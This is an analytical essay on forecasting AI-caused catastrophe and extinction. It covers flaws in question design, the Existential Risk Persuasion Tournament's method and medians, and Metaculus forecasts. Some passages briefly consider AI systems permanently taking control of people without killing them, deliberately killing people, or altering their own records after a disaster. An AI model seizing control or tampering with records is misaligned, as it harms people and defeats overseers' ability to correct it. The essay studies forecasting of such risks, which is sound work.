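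A famine is even harder to attribute to AI. Suppose an AI system that balances electricity grids fails across several continents, fertiliser plants and water pumps stop, and a billion people starve over the next three years. Hunger is the immediate cause of death, and governments that hoarded grain share the blame. Most of the deaths also come more than a year after the failure, so the "but for" test works only if the judge treats the failure as the event. The scenario is plausible. When LEAP asked about a much smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Two Metaculus questions on smaller AI malfunctions exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Such a rule would exclude the famine if the grid's operators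 had ignored the alarms.

### Alive but powerless

If AI systems permanently took control without killing anyone, every question in the first table would resolve "no". Greenblatt's objection to the million-year definition was about outcomes like this, and it applies more strongly to questions based on the number of deaths.

One XPT team thought AI was more likely to take control of people than to kill them en masse. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, the team argued that an AI with any interest in people would probably aim "to control and not destroy" them, since they might be useful to it. The team gave this as a reason for a lower forecast of catastrophe, which was valid under the tournament's rules. A forecaster who came to expect permanent control by AI instead of mass death would have to lower both the catastrophe and extinction forecasts, even if they were just as worried as before.

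McCaslin and colleagues tried to write a question about loss of control that someone could answer. An expert they interviewed had suggested, as a warning sign, that AI might lock many people out of control over their own lives in some area of administration, and that the response would be inadequate. The team's question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in any one country do at least one of the following:

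- keep 1% of the population from a substantial part of their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long
- stop 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months
- restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year

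On average, the eight superforecasters who rated the questions expected the answer to this one to remove 3.55 percent of their uncertainty about whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. Only a question about large-scale deaths and an ineffective response scored higher.

As a measure of lost freedom, though, the question can produce both false positives and false negatives. The study notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 for reasons linked to possible financial crime, which is more than one account for every hundred people. If AI fraud detection did the same and the accounts stayed frozen for a year, the answer could be yes even in a country that still governed itself. The answer would be no if an AI made every important decision but left people free to travel, vote and spend their money. The question also leaves out the expert's condition about an inadequate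 response.

LEAP asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian by 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid. The index can track this every year, but it measures how people govern one another, and a country can leave the authoritarian category. Even four or more authoritarian countries would therefore be weak evidence that humanity had permanently lost control to AI.

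### Disasters that begin near the deadline

Suppose an AI-caused disaster begins in 2099, kills seven billion people that year and leaves the rest to starve, until fewer than 5,000 are alive in 2103. The catastrophe questions would resolve yes, but the extinction questions would resolve no because their deadline is 2100. A fixed deadline therefore excludes more extinctions than catastrophes, since extinction takes longer.

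The problem is larger for near-extinction because the period is longer. The near-extinction question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) closes on 31 December 2099 and is due to resolve on 15 June 2101. A catastrophe that started after June 2076 would have less than the full 25 years to reach the 95 percent threshold before that date. If one began in 2090, had killed 60 percent of people by 2101 and reached 95 percent in 2110, the moderators would have to either wait nine years longer than planned or give an answer that later turned out to be wrong.

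Short deadlines cause a similar difficulty. In its mid-2026 survey, LEAP asked for a forecast for 2030. The definition allows five years to reach the ten percent threshold, but a five-year period that began after the survey would not end until at least 2031. A catastrophe would therefore have to reach the threshold in less than five years to count by 2030.

Forecasts for later dates give some idea of how much a 2100 deadline could leave out. Hadshar reports that, after the XPT, its superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) arrived by 2070. Two thirds of their estimated risk by 2200 was for the century after 2100, though much of that presumably came from disasters that would also begin after 2100, which a 2100 question should exclude. The experts' estimate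 rose only from 6 to 7 percent between the two dates.

A better design sets a separate deadline for extinction, measured from the date of the disaster. In Metaculus' question on whether extinction would occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million, only the fall has to happen by 2100. If the population fell below that level in 2099, extinction as late as 2119 would still count.

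### Who would resolve the question?

Even a well-documented event can need a ruling on whether it counts. LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The judges had a dated government order, a clear rule and time to compare them.

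After a catastrophe that killed about a tenth of humanity, more than seven billion people would remain, probably including some who could judge the forecasts. They would still need a reliable death toll. The difference between 9 and 11 percent dead is 164 million people, and the worst losses might be in countries whose registry offices had stopped working. The World Health Organization published its estimate of deaths from the first two years of COVID-19 only in May 2022, and it had to use models for many countries that lacked data. To find the cause, investigators would also need access to the AI system's records, which would have to have survived without the system altering them.

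If 95 percent of people died, the 410 million survivors could in principle hold a census, but they might take decades to rebuild the communications it would require. If the number of survivors were near the threshold for extinction, the survivors could not count themselves. A group of 300 on one coast would have no way to learn whether 4,000 or 40,000 people were alive elsewhere. If an AI had deliberately killed the others, it might be the only one able to count who was left.

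The extinction questions are much easier to resolve as "no" than as "yes", because anyone can do so if billions of people are alive in 2100. Forecasters can therefore expect to be scored on extinction only if it has not happened. Whoever gave the lowest probability will then score best, even if they underestimated a real danger that humanity happened to escape.

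## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast, and how well does it hold up?

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Participants gave these forecasts after four months of online debate, during which they mostly did not change their minds.

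### The participants and their task

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's post swaps these counts, but it also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so its total of 80 superforecasters cannot be right. To find experts, the institute wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to share the invitation. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI.

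Every participant forecast the chance of catastrophe and of extinction, from several causes, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, on topics like the cost of training the largest AI model. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent about six months writing definitions, and that the definition of an AI-caused catastrophe was about three pages long.

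The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants gave their first forecasts in private.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

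Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the institute paid the winners cash prizes, which is why the tournament's name includes "persuasion". The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Such rewards don't work for a question about 2100, because few people will think harder now for a prize they may not live to collect.

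### Paying people to predict each other

The institute's solution was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a prize inversely proportional to the squared error. Suppose one team's median forecast for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 1 percent, and two members of another team predict that this median will be 2 percent and 5 percent. Their errors are one and four percentage points, so the first forecaster would earn sixteen times as much as the second.

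One worry is that people will study each other's prejudices instead of the question. The paper addresses this with an imaginary contest in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win money only if all three answers match. All three could win by answering zero. But if Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the contest does, their best chance of a match is to do the modelling too.

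That argument holds only if people who work hard on a question expect each other to reach the same answer. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed so widely that no single answer could represent both groups. The organisers therefore asked participants for three numbers on each long-run question: their own belief, their prediction of what superforecasters would say, and their prediction of what the experts would say. Scoring these predictions can show which participants understand both groups, but not which group is right.

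Private knowledge is another difficulty. If an AI researcher knew from unpublished work that models were about to improve sharply, they would earn the most by leaving that knowledge out of their prediction of the superforecasters' median, because the superforecasters didn't have it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. This is reassuring if the fact is in an obscure newspaper article, but less so if it is an understanding that takes years in a laboratory to acquire.

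The squared-error rule also works poorly for small probabilities. If the true median is 0.38 percent, predictions of 0.01 and 0.75 percent are equally far from it and earn equal prizes, although the first is off by a factor of 38 and the second by a factor of about two.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public forecast short-run events. A third had no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for forecasting close to the actual outcome, and a third earned money for forecasting close to what superforecasters had said. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. Nobody has been able to run the same test on questions that take 80 years to settle.

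Reciprocal scoring has limited relevance to the XPT's headline figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the main report mostly uses participants' own beliefs, which were not directly rewarded. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary surveys, and the prizes may have made people think harder in general, but no payment depended on a participant's personal forecast of extinction.

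### The AI forecasts

These are the median answers, as Hadshar reports them:

| Group | Outcome from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (30) | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (88) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and experts put it 200 times as high. For extinction by 2100, the experts' figure is only about eight times as high, but the gap in percentage points grows from almost nothing to 2.6.

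Karger thinks the purpose of a forecast determines whether to compare the ratio or the level. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability of extinction by the damage it would do, because the experts' number gives an answer eight times as large as the superforecasters'. The level matters to a government that wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5 percent. It would already have met that goal if the superforecasters' 2.13 percent were right, but would have to remove more than half of the risk if the experts' 12 percent were right.

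The two groups disagreed less about AI's abilities than about its effects. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, to exist by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050. But the experts gave a 25 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 to 3 percent. In the team discussions, the less worried participants expected regulators and companies to hold back systems that looked dangerous, and were more hopeful that researchers would learn to make AI follow human values. The more worried participants expected people to hand critical systems over to AI anyway, because it would be much more efficient.

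### The people who predicted others best

Participants with high reciprocal scores were less worried than the rest. The institute picked out the top fifth of each group:

| Group | Outcome from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top superforecasters (16) | Catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Top AI experts (5) | Catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Top superforecasters (16) | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
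| Top AI experts (5) | Extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The five experts who scored best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, far below the median for all the experts and also below the one for superforecasters as a whole. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be good at predicting the world, this is a reason to think the risk is lower than the main medians imply.

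That reading deserves caution, partly because five people are too few for a reliable median. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups did equally well at predicting experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so they may know their friends' views without knowing more about AI.

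The scoring may also penalize unusual opinions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. People often assume that others think roughly as they do. In a tournament where most participants gave low probabilities, anyone who made that assumption and believed the probability was high would score badly, even if they were right.

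### If human-level AI arrives by 2070

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how the forecasts depended on progress in AI, which the tournament itself had not asked. Superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1 percent chance if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, and AI experts gave it 6 percent. During the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who replied to the survey had given a median of 0.225 percent for AI extinction by 2100, and the AI experts who replied had given 2 percent.

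The survey also included an economic condition, "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds the highest earlier annual figure by more than 15 percent. The superforecasters again said 1 percent, but the experts said only 3 percent. The experts seem to have considered AI that can cheaply replace human workers more dangerous than an economic boom of that size.

Hadshar's description of the superforecasters' change as a more than fourfold rise in the risk of extinction from AI may be too strong. The survey question, as quoted in the post, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming a cause. The survey's medians, 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts of all kinds, were the same as the main tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100. Some respondents surely had AI in mind, since the question began with it. Others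 may have answered for all causes combined, and if so, the assumption about AI changed their estimates less than the comparison suggests.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and asteroids

The superforecasters' medians for other dangers, all by 2100, put the AI figures in proportion:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
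| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

The two rows on pathogens come from the survey after the tournament. The institute's funders feared that a long public discussion could spread dangerous information, so participants answered those questions once, with no teams and no debate. These two rows are closer to an ordinary opinion poll than the others.

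Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. In the near future, they thought nuclear war was far more likely than AI to do either. They gave it a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 50 times their figure for AI. They also ranked nuclear war above engineered pathogens, which would surprise some specialists in existential risk. Toby Ord had guessed that engineered pandemics were more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe over the coming century.

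The median forecasts for separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent that the same people gave to extinction from any cause. The institute asked about the total separately, and medians don't have to add up. Forecasters may also have left room for dangers that nobody had listed. But a gap this large is a reason not to read much into the second digit of any of these numbers. The forecasts for separate causes of catastrophe add up to 7.98 percent, which is closer to the 9.05 percent given for catastrophe from any cause.

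Experts and superforecasters both put the risk from asteroids and similar natural causes at about 0.004 percent. Karger finds this reassuring because it rules out the simplest explanation of their dispute over AI, that the experts inflate every small probability. The two groups agreed where there was a record to work from, such as the one geologists and astronomers have of past impacts.

Participants who gave low forecasts for AI still thought it deserved attention. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question about how to spend $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks, where superforecasters put nuclear war first in their answers after the tournament. Hadshar's explanation is that they saw AI as underfunded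 at existing levels of spending.

### Disagreement inside the groups

The superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and their answers did not cluster near the median of 0.38 percent, or about one in 260. Among those who gave a nonzero chance, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, which is a narrower range but still a wide one.

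According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, seven participants answered exactly zero for extinction from AI, and six of them were superforecasters. Ten answered zero for extinction from nuclear war. Five superforecasters, and no experts, answered zero for extinction from any cause. Under the rules of probability, no evidence can raise an estimate that starts at zero, so presumably most of these five were rounding down.

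Answers of zero have little effect on a median, but they would make some other summaries unusable. A geometric mean multiplies all the answers together and takes a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. An analyst who wants to use it has to exclude the people who answered zero or replace their answers with an arbitrary small number.

The published error margins can give a false impression of agreement. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarked on how narrow they were. For extinction from any cause, the top of the superforecasters' 95 percent interval was only about twice the bottom. Another commenter explained that the interval is for the group's median. With dozens of forecasters, many of whom give round numbers, the median can be quite stable even when individual forecasts differ by factors of thousands or millions.

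Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Some may be pessimistic by temperament, or they may have concluded that the world is fragile or that advances in AI would make both pandemics and wars more likely. Karger admits that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Four months of argument

The tournament's designers had hoped that discussion would bring the participants' forecasts closer together. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent, and the experts' fell from 6 to 3 percent. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, mostly because the experts lowered their forecasts. The experts' estimate was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and eight times at the end. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to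 make much of the change. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if every forecast was independent, and the forecasters had spent months reading each other's comments.

The experts' median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind. By one count, 51 percent of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median of those who stayed would fall. Karger argues that the dropout is a big problem for measuring persuasion but not for the final forecasts, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either, though the claim about those who left is hard to check.

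Karger and colleagues suggest why the participants kept disagreeing. If they had been weighing weak evidence about the distant future carefully and with open minds, their views should have moved closer together. Instead, they behaved more like people who look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and who feel free to do so because no one will ever show them they were wrong. In support of this, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when they could soon be proved wrong.

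The same pattern could also arise without bias. A person who expects AI to develop at an ordinary pace until 2030 can still believe that the systems of 2080 will be lethal, and their forecasts would look moderate in the short run and extreme in the long run.

In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants partly blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on the first forecast for a single pandemic question and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant kept wanting to discuss the disagreement properly on a call. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing".

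Better conversation might not have helped much. In the later study that used the million-year definition of collapse, the worried and sceptical participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone. Karger says the two sides largely understood each other's arguments by the end. The worried participants still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

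### Five percent or one in 15 million?

In a side experiment, the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Their median forecast was 2 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. This is the most awkward finding for all such forecasts, and Karger first wondered what the tournament had added.

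The researchers then asked the same people again, this time requesting odds in the form "1 in X" and supplying eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. The respondents had learned nothing new about AI, war or disease in between.

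The experiment changed the wording and the examples together, so its results can't show which one made the difference. One commenter on the announcement blamed the percentages. The commenter argued that people are used to seeing percentages in election polls, where they run from about 5 to 95, and odds in lotteries, so "0.1 percent" sounds tiny and "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming even though they are equal. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more and offered a small bet on it.

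A follow-up gives some support to the second view. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples, several respondents chose the new lowest number. Psychologists call this tendency to settle near a number one has been shown anchoring. As Karger says, these respondents may also never have had a number in mind and only wanted to convey that extinction is about as unlikely as anything can be.

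Neither question format is neutral, so the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The first format may well have pushed estimates up, because someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer below 1% other than zero. The second showed people a list of very rare events, which may have led them to treat human extinction as similarly rare.

Examples can help people estimate small probabilities. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000. Lightning is a fair comparison for stings, but nobody knows what would be a fair comparison for AI.

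As of September 2024, the institute had not run the experiment on superforecasters or experts to see whether their numbers also depend on the format. An institute employee, replying to commenters in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in both groups because most of the experts came in with settled views and superforecasters are comfortable with odds and percentages. The commenter accepted this but noted that even a thousandfold drop, far smaller than the public's, would reduce the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000.

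Karger tells a story to show how poorly people's descriptions of a risk can match the probabilities they give. A New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and gave a figure of about 15 percent.

### Whose opinions are these?

The experts were volunteers, and Karger describes them as a convenience sample. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. The volunteers were also younger than the people usually called experts. A sample drawn, for example, from all researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences might have given quite different answers, and would have made it clear which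 group the median represented.

Who chose to take part could have skewed the results in either direction. Karger suspects that some of the most worried specialists stayed away because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise would be boring. One commenter proposed that personality mattered, since spending months forecasting with strangers is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a peculiar choice for a busy academic, and people who make peculiar choices may also be readier to accept unusual arguments about the end of the world.

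Karger worries less about a skewed sample among the experts because their forecasts resemble those in earlier surveys of specialists. That resemblance is reassuring only if the earlier surveys reached a different sort of person. If they also relied on volunteers who already took the subject seriously, their results would resemble the XPT's whether or not its sample was skewed.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament's report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Among other things, the evaluators wanted more statistical measures and formal inference. The *International Journal of Forecasting* published a shorter version of the work in 2025. It seems to have taken up some of the evaluators' comments, but not the request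 for more statistical measures and formal inference.

People still use the tournament's numbers despite these problems, partly because they have nothing better. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the forecasts as the "gold standard" on biological catastrophe, while allowing that they may be wrong. Its conclusions about whether faster science is worth the danger depend heavily on whether one believes the superforecasters or the experts. In such cases, Karger advises running the calculation with both sets of numbers. If the answer stays the same, the dispute doesn't matter for that purpose, and if it changes, the conclusion should be that nobody knows. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low.

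### What had happened by 2025

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. All the XPT's figures reflect what they believed then, and they might answer very differently now.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a count that probably treats each deadline as a separate question). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* sets out how the participants had done. On AI they had been much too cautious. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI models, and a fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

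| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row, which is evidence that they understood the pace of AI better than the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the rows together would make the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' view of AI as under the superforecasters', but that calculation wrongly treats the results as independent.

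Both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology, so the superforecasters were not uniformly pessimistic about technology. The experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

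Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules tend to predict well. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster could foresee a sharp break with the past, such as an AI catastrophe.

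The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that participants whose forecasts about 2024 were more accurate were about as worried about extinction as the rest.

Faster AI progress should still make anyone who accepts the participants' answers to the post-tournament survey more worried about extinction. A superforecaster who gave the median answers, and has since become certain that AI able to replace human labour will arrive by 2070, would now put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. An AI expert who gave the median expert answers and became equally certain would put it at 6 percent. Their forecasts would remain about as far apart as before.

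More results will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts put it at 9 percent.

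## What do the Metaculus catastrophe questions forecast?

The XPT stopped collecting forecasts in October 2022. Besiroglu's Ragnarök series on Metaculus still accepts forecasts from anyone with an account, so it shows how opinion has moved since. Its newest public figures, from October 2025 and mid-2026, imply about a 9 percent chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and about a 2.6 percent chance that it will cause near-extinction. Each of these percentages is the product of forecasts on several questions, which different groups of people answered.

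### Three linked questions

The series splits a forecast of near-extinction from AI into three questions:

1. Will the human population fall by at least ten percent in any period of five years by 2100?
2. If such a catastrophe occurs, will it be due to an AI failure?
3. If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by 95 percent or more?

The second and third questions ask for conditional probabilities, so the answers multiply. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given":

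P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(due to AI | catastrophe)

P(AI near-extinction) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(95 percent fall | AI catastrophe)

For each question, Metaculus displays a "Community Prediction", which according to its *FAQ* is the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more. In October 2024, the predictions for the three questions were 30, 37 and 68 percent. Together they imply a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe this century, an 11.1 percent chance of one due to AI, and about a 7.5 percent chance of one in which AI kills nearly everyone. The same page displayed 22 percent for a parallel question about catastrophes from "other risks". Mistakenly using that number instead of 68 percent would lower the estimate for near-extinction from AI from 7.5 to 2.4 percent.

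| Date | Catastrophe from any cause | Due to AI | AI catastrophe reaches 95% | Implied AI catastrophe | Implied AI near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| Late 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Mid-2026 | 35% (October 2025) | 25% | 30% | 8.8% | 2.6% |

The second and third answers in the last row are what Metaculus displayed in mid-2026. The 35 percent is from late October 2025, when 413 people had answered Besiroglu's question about a catastrophe from any cause.

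The implied chance of an AI catastrophe fell only slightly over this period, but the implied chance of near-extinction fell by almost two thirds. Most of that drop came from the third question, which went from 68 percent in October 2024 to 22 percent in August 2025 and then back up to 30. The small number of forecasters is a likelier explanation than developments in AI, since no obvious event in those ten months would make a catastrophe so much less likely to be nearly total. The question had 226 forecasters in October 2024 and gained about 80 over the following year. Because the site gives recent forecasts more weight, a few dozen new or revised answers could move the median a long way.

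### Why the products are rough

Multiplying medians doesn't give the median of what people believe. Suppose three forecasters answer the first two questions like this:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Due to AI | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 9% |

The median forecaster in this example puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 9 percent, but the product of the two medians is 6 percent. Metaculus doesn't publish each forecaster's set of answers, so outsiders can't work out how large this error is in the real data.

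Multiplying the average answers instead of the medians gives higher forecasts. Around October 2024, the averages were 36.1 percent for Besiroglu's question on any catastrophe, 40.2 percent for Metaculus' question on AI as the cause, and 60 percent for near-extinction. Multiplying the first two gives 14.5 percent for an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives 8.7 percent for near-extinction.

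Forecasters also disagree much more than the table suggests. In August 2025, Besiroglu's question showed a range of 10 to 60 percent around the 35 percent forecast for any catastrophe. In about January 2025, Metaculus gave a range of 15 to 75 percent for AI being the cause of such a catastrophe. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives a 1.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying the high ends gives 45 percent.

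More than one catastrophe could also happen by 2100. If a nuclear war killed a billion people in 2035 and an AI system killed another billion in 2070, it would be unclear whether AI caused "the" catastrophe in the second question. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Besiroglu's post about the series, noted that the questions seemed to cover any catastrophe by 2100, not only the first. If so, the shares for AI, nuclear war and the other causes could add up to more than 100 percent without contradiction.

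Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and Besiroglu's essay *A Global Catastrophe This Century* warns that the people most concerned about these risks are probably the most likely to enter and update forecasts. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which would strengthen that bias because someone who updates every few months counts for more than someone who answered once in 2019.

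### Forecasts weighted by track record

Besiroglu's post reports a different set of numbers. They come from the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people who have done well on questions that have already resolved. It also "extremises" the result, meaning that it moves the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent when many strong forecasters agree. The reasoning is that if several people independently find something unlikely, their combined evidence should make it more unlikely than any of them thinks. As an illustration, a forecast of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Raising the 9 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6 percent. (Metaculus uses its own formula, and this one is only an example.)

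Besiroglu gives these figures for two dates, except for the last row, which treats the causes as independent and combines them:

| Cause | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Catastrophe, September 2023 | Near-extinction, June 2022 | Near-extinction, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
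| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | not given | not given |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| At least one cause | 9.3% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Forecasters' probabilities of an AI catastrophe and of near-extinction from AI both roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the weighted answer to the third question in the chain, how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone if it happened. That answer rose only from 51 to 55 percent.

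The 6.16 percent from September 2023 and the 11.1 percent from October 2024 come from different methods, which give different answers even on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't show that the risk nearly doubled again. In May 2021, a commenter on Besiroglu's post saw a public forecast of 24 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. A Metaculus employee replied that the weighted forecast for the same question was lower, though above 14 percent.

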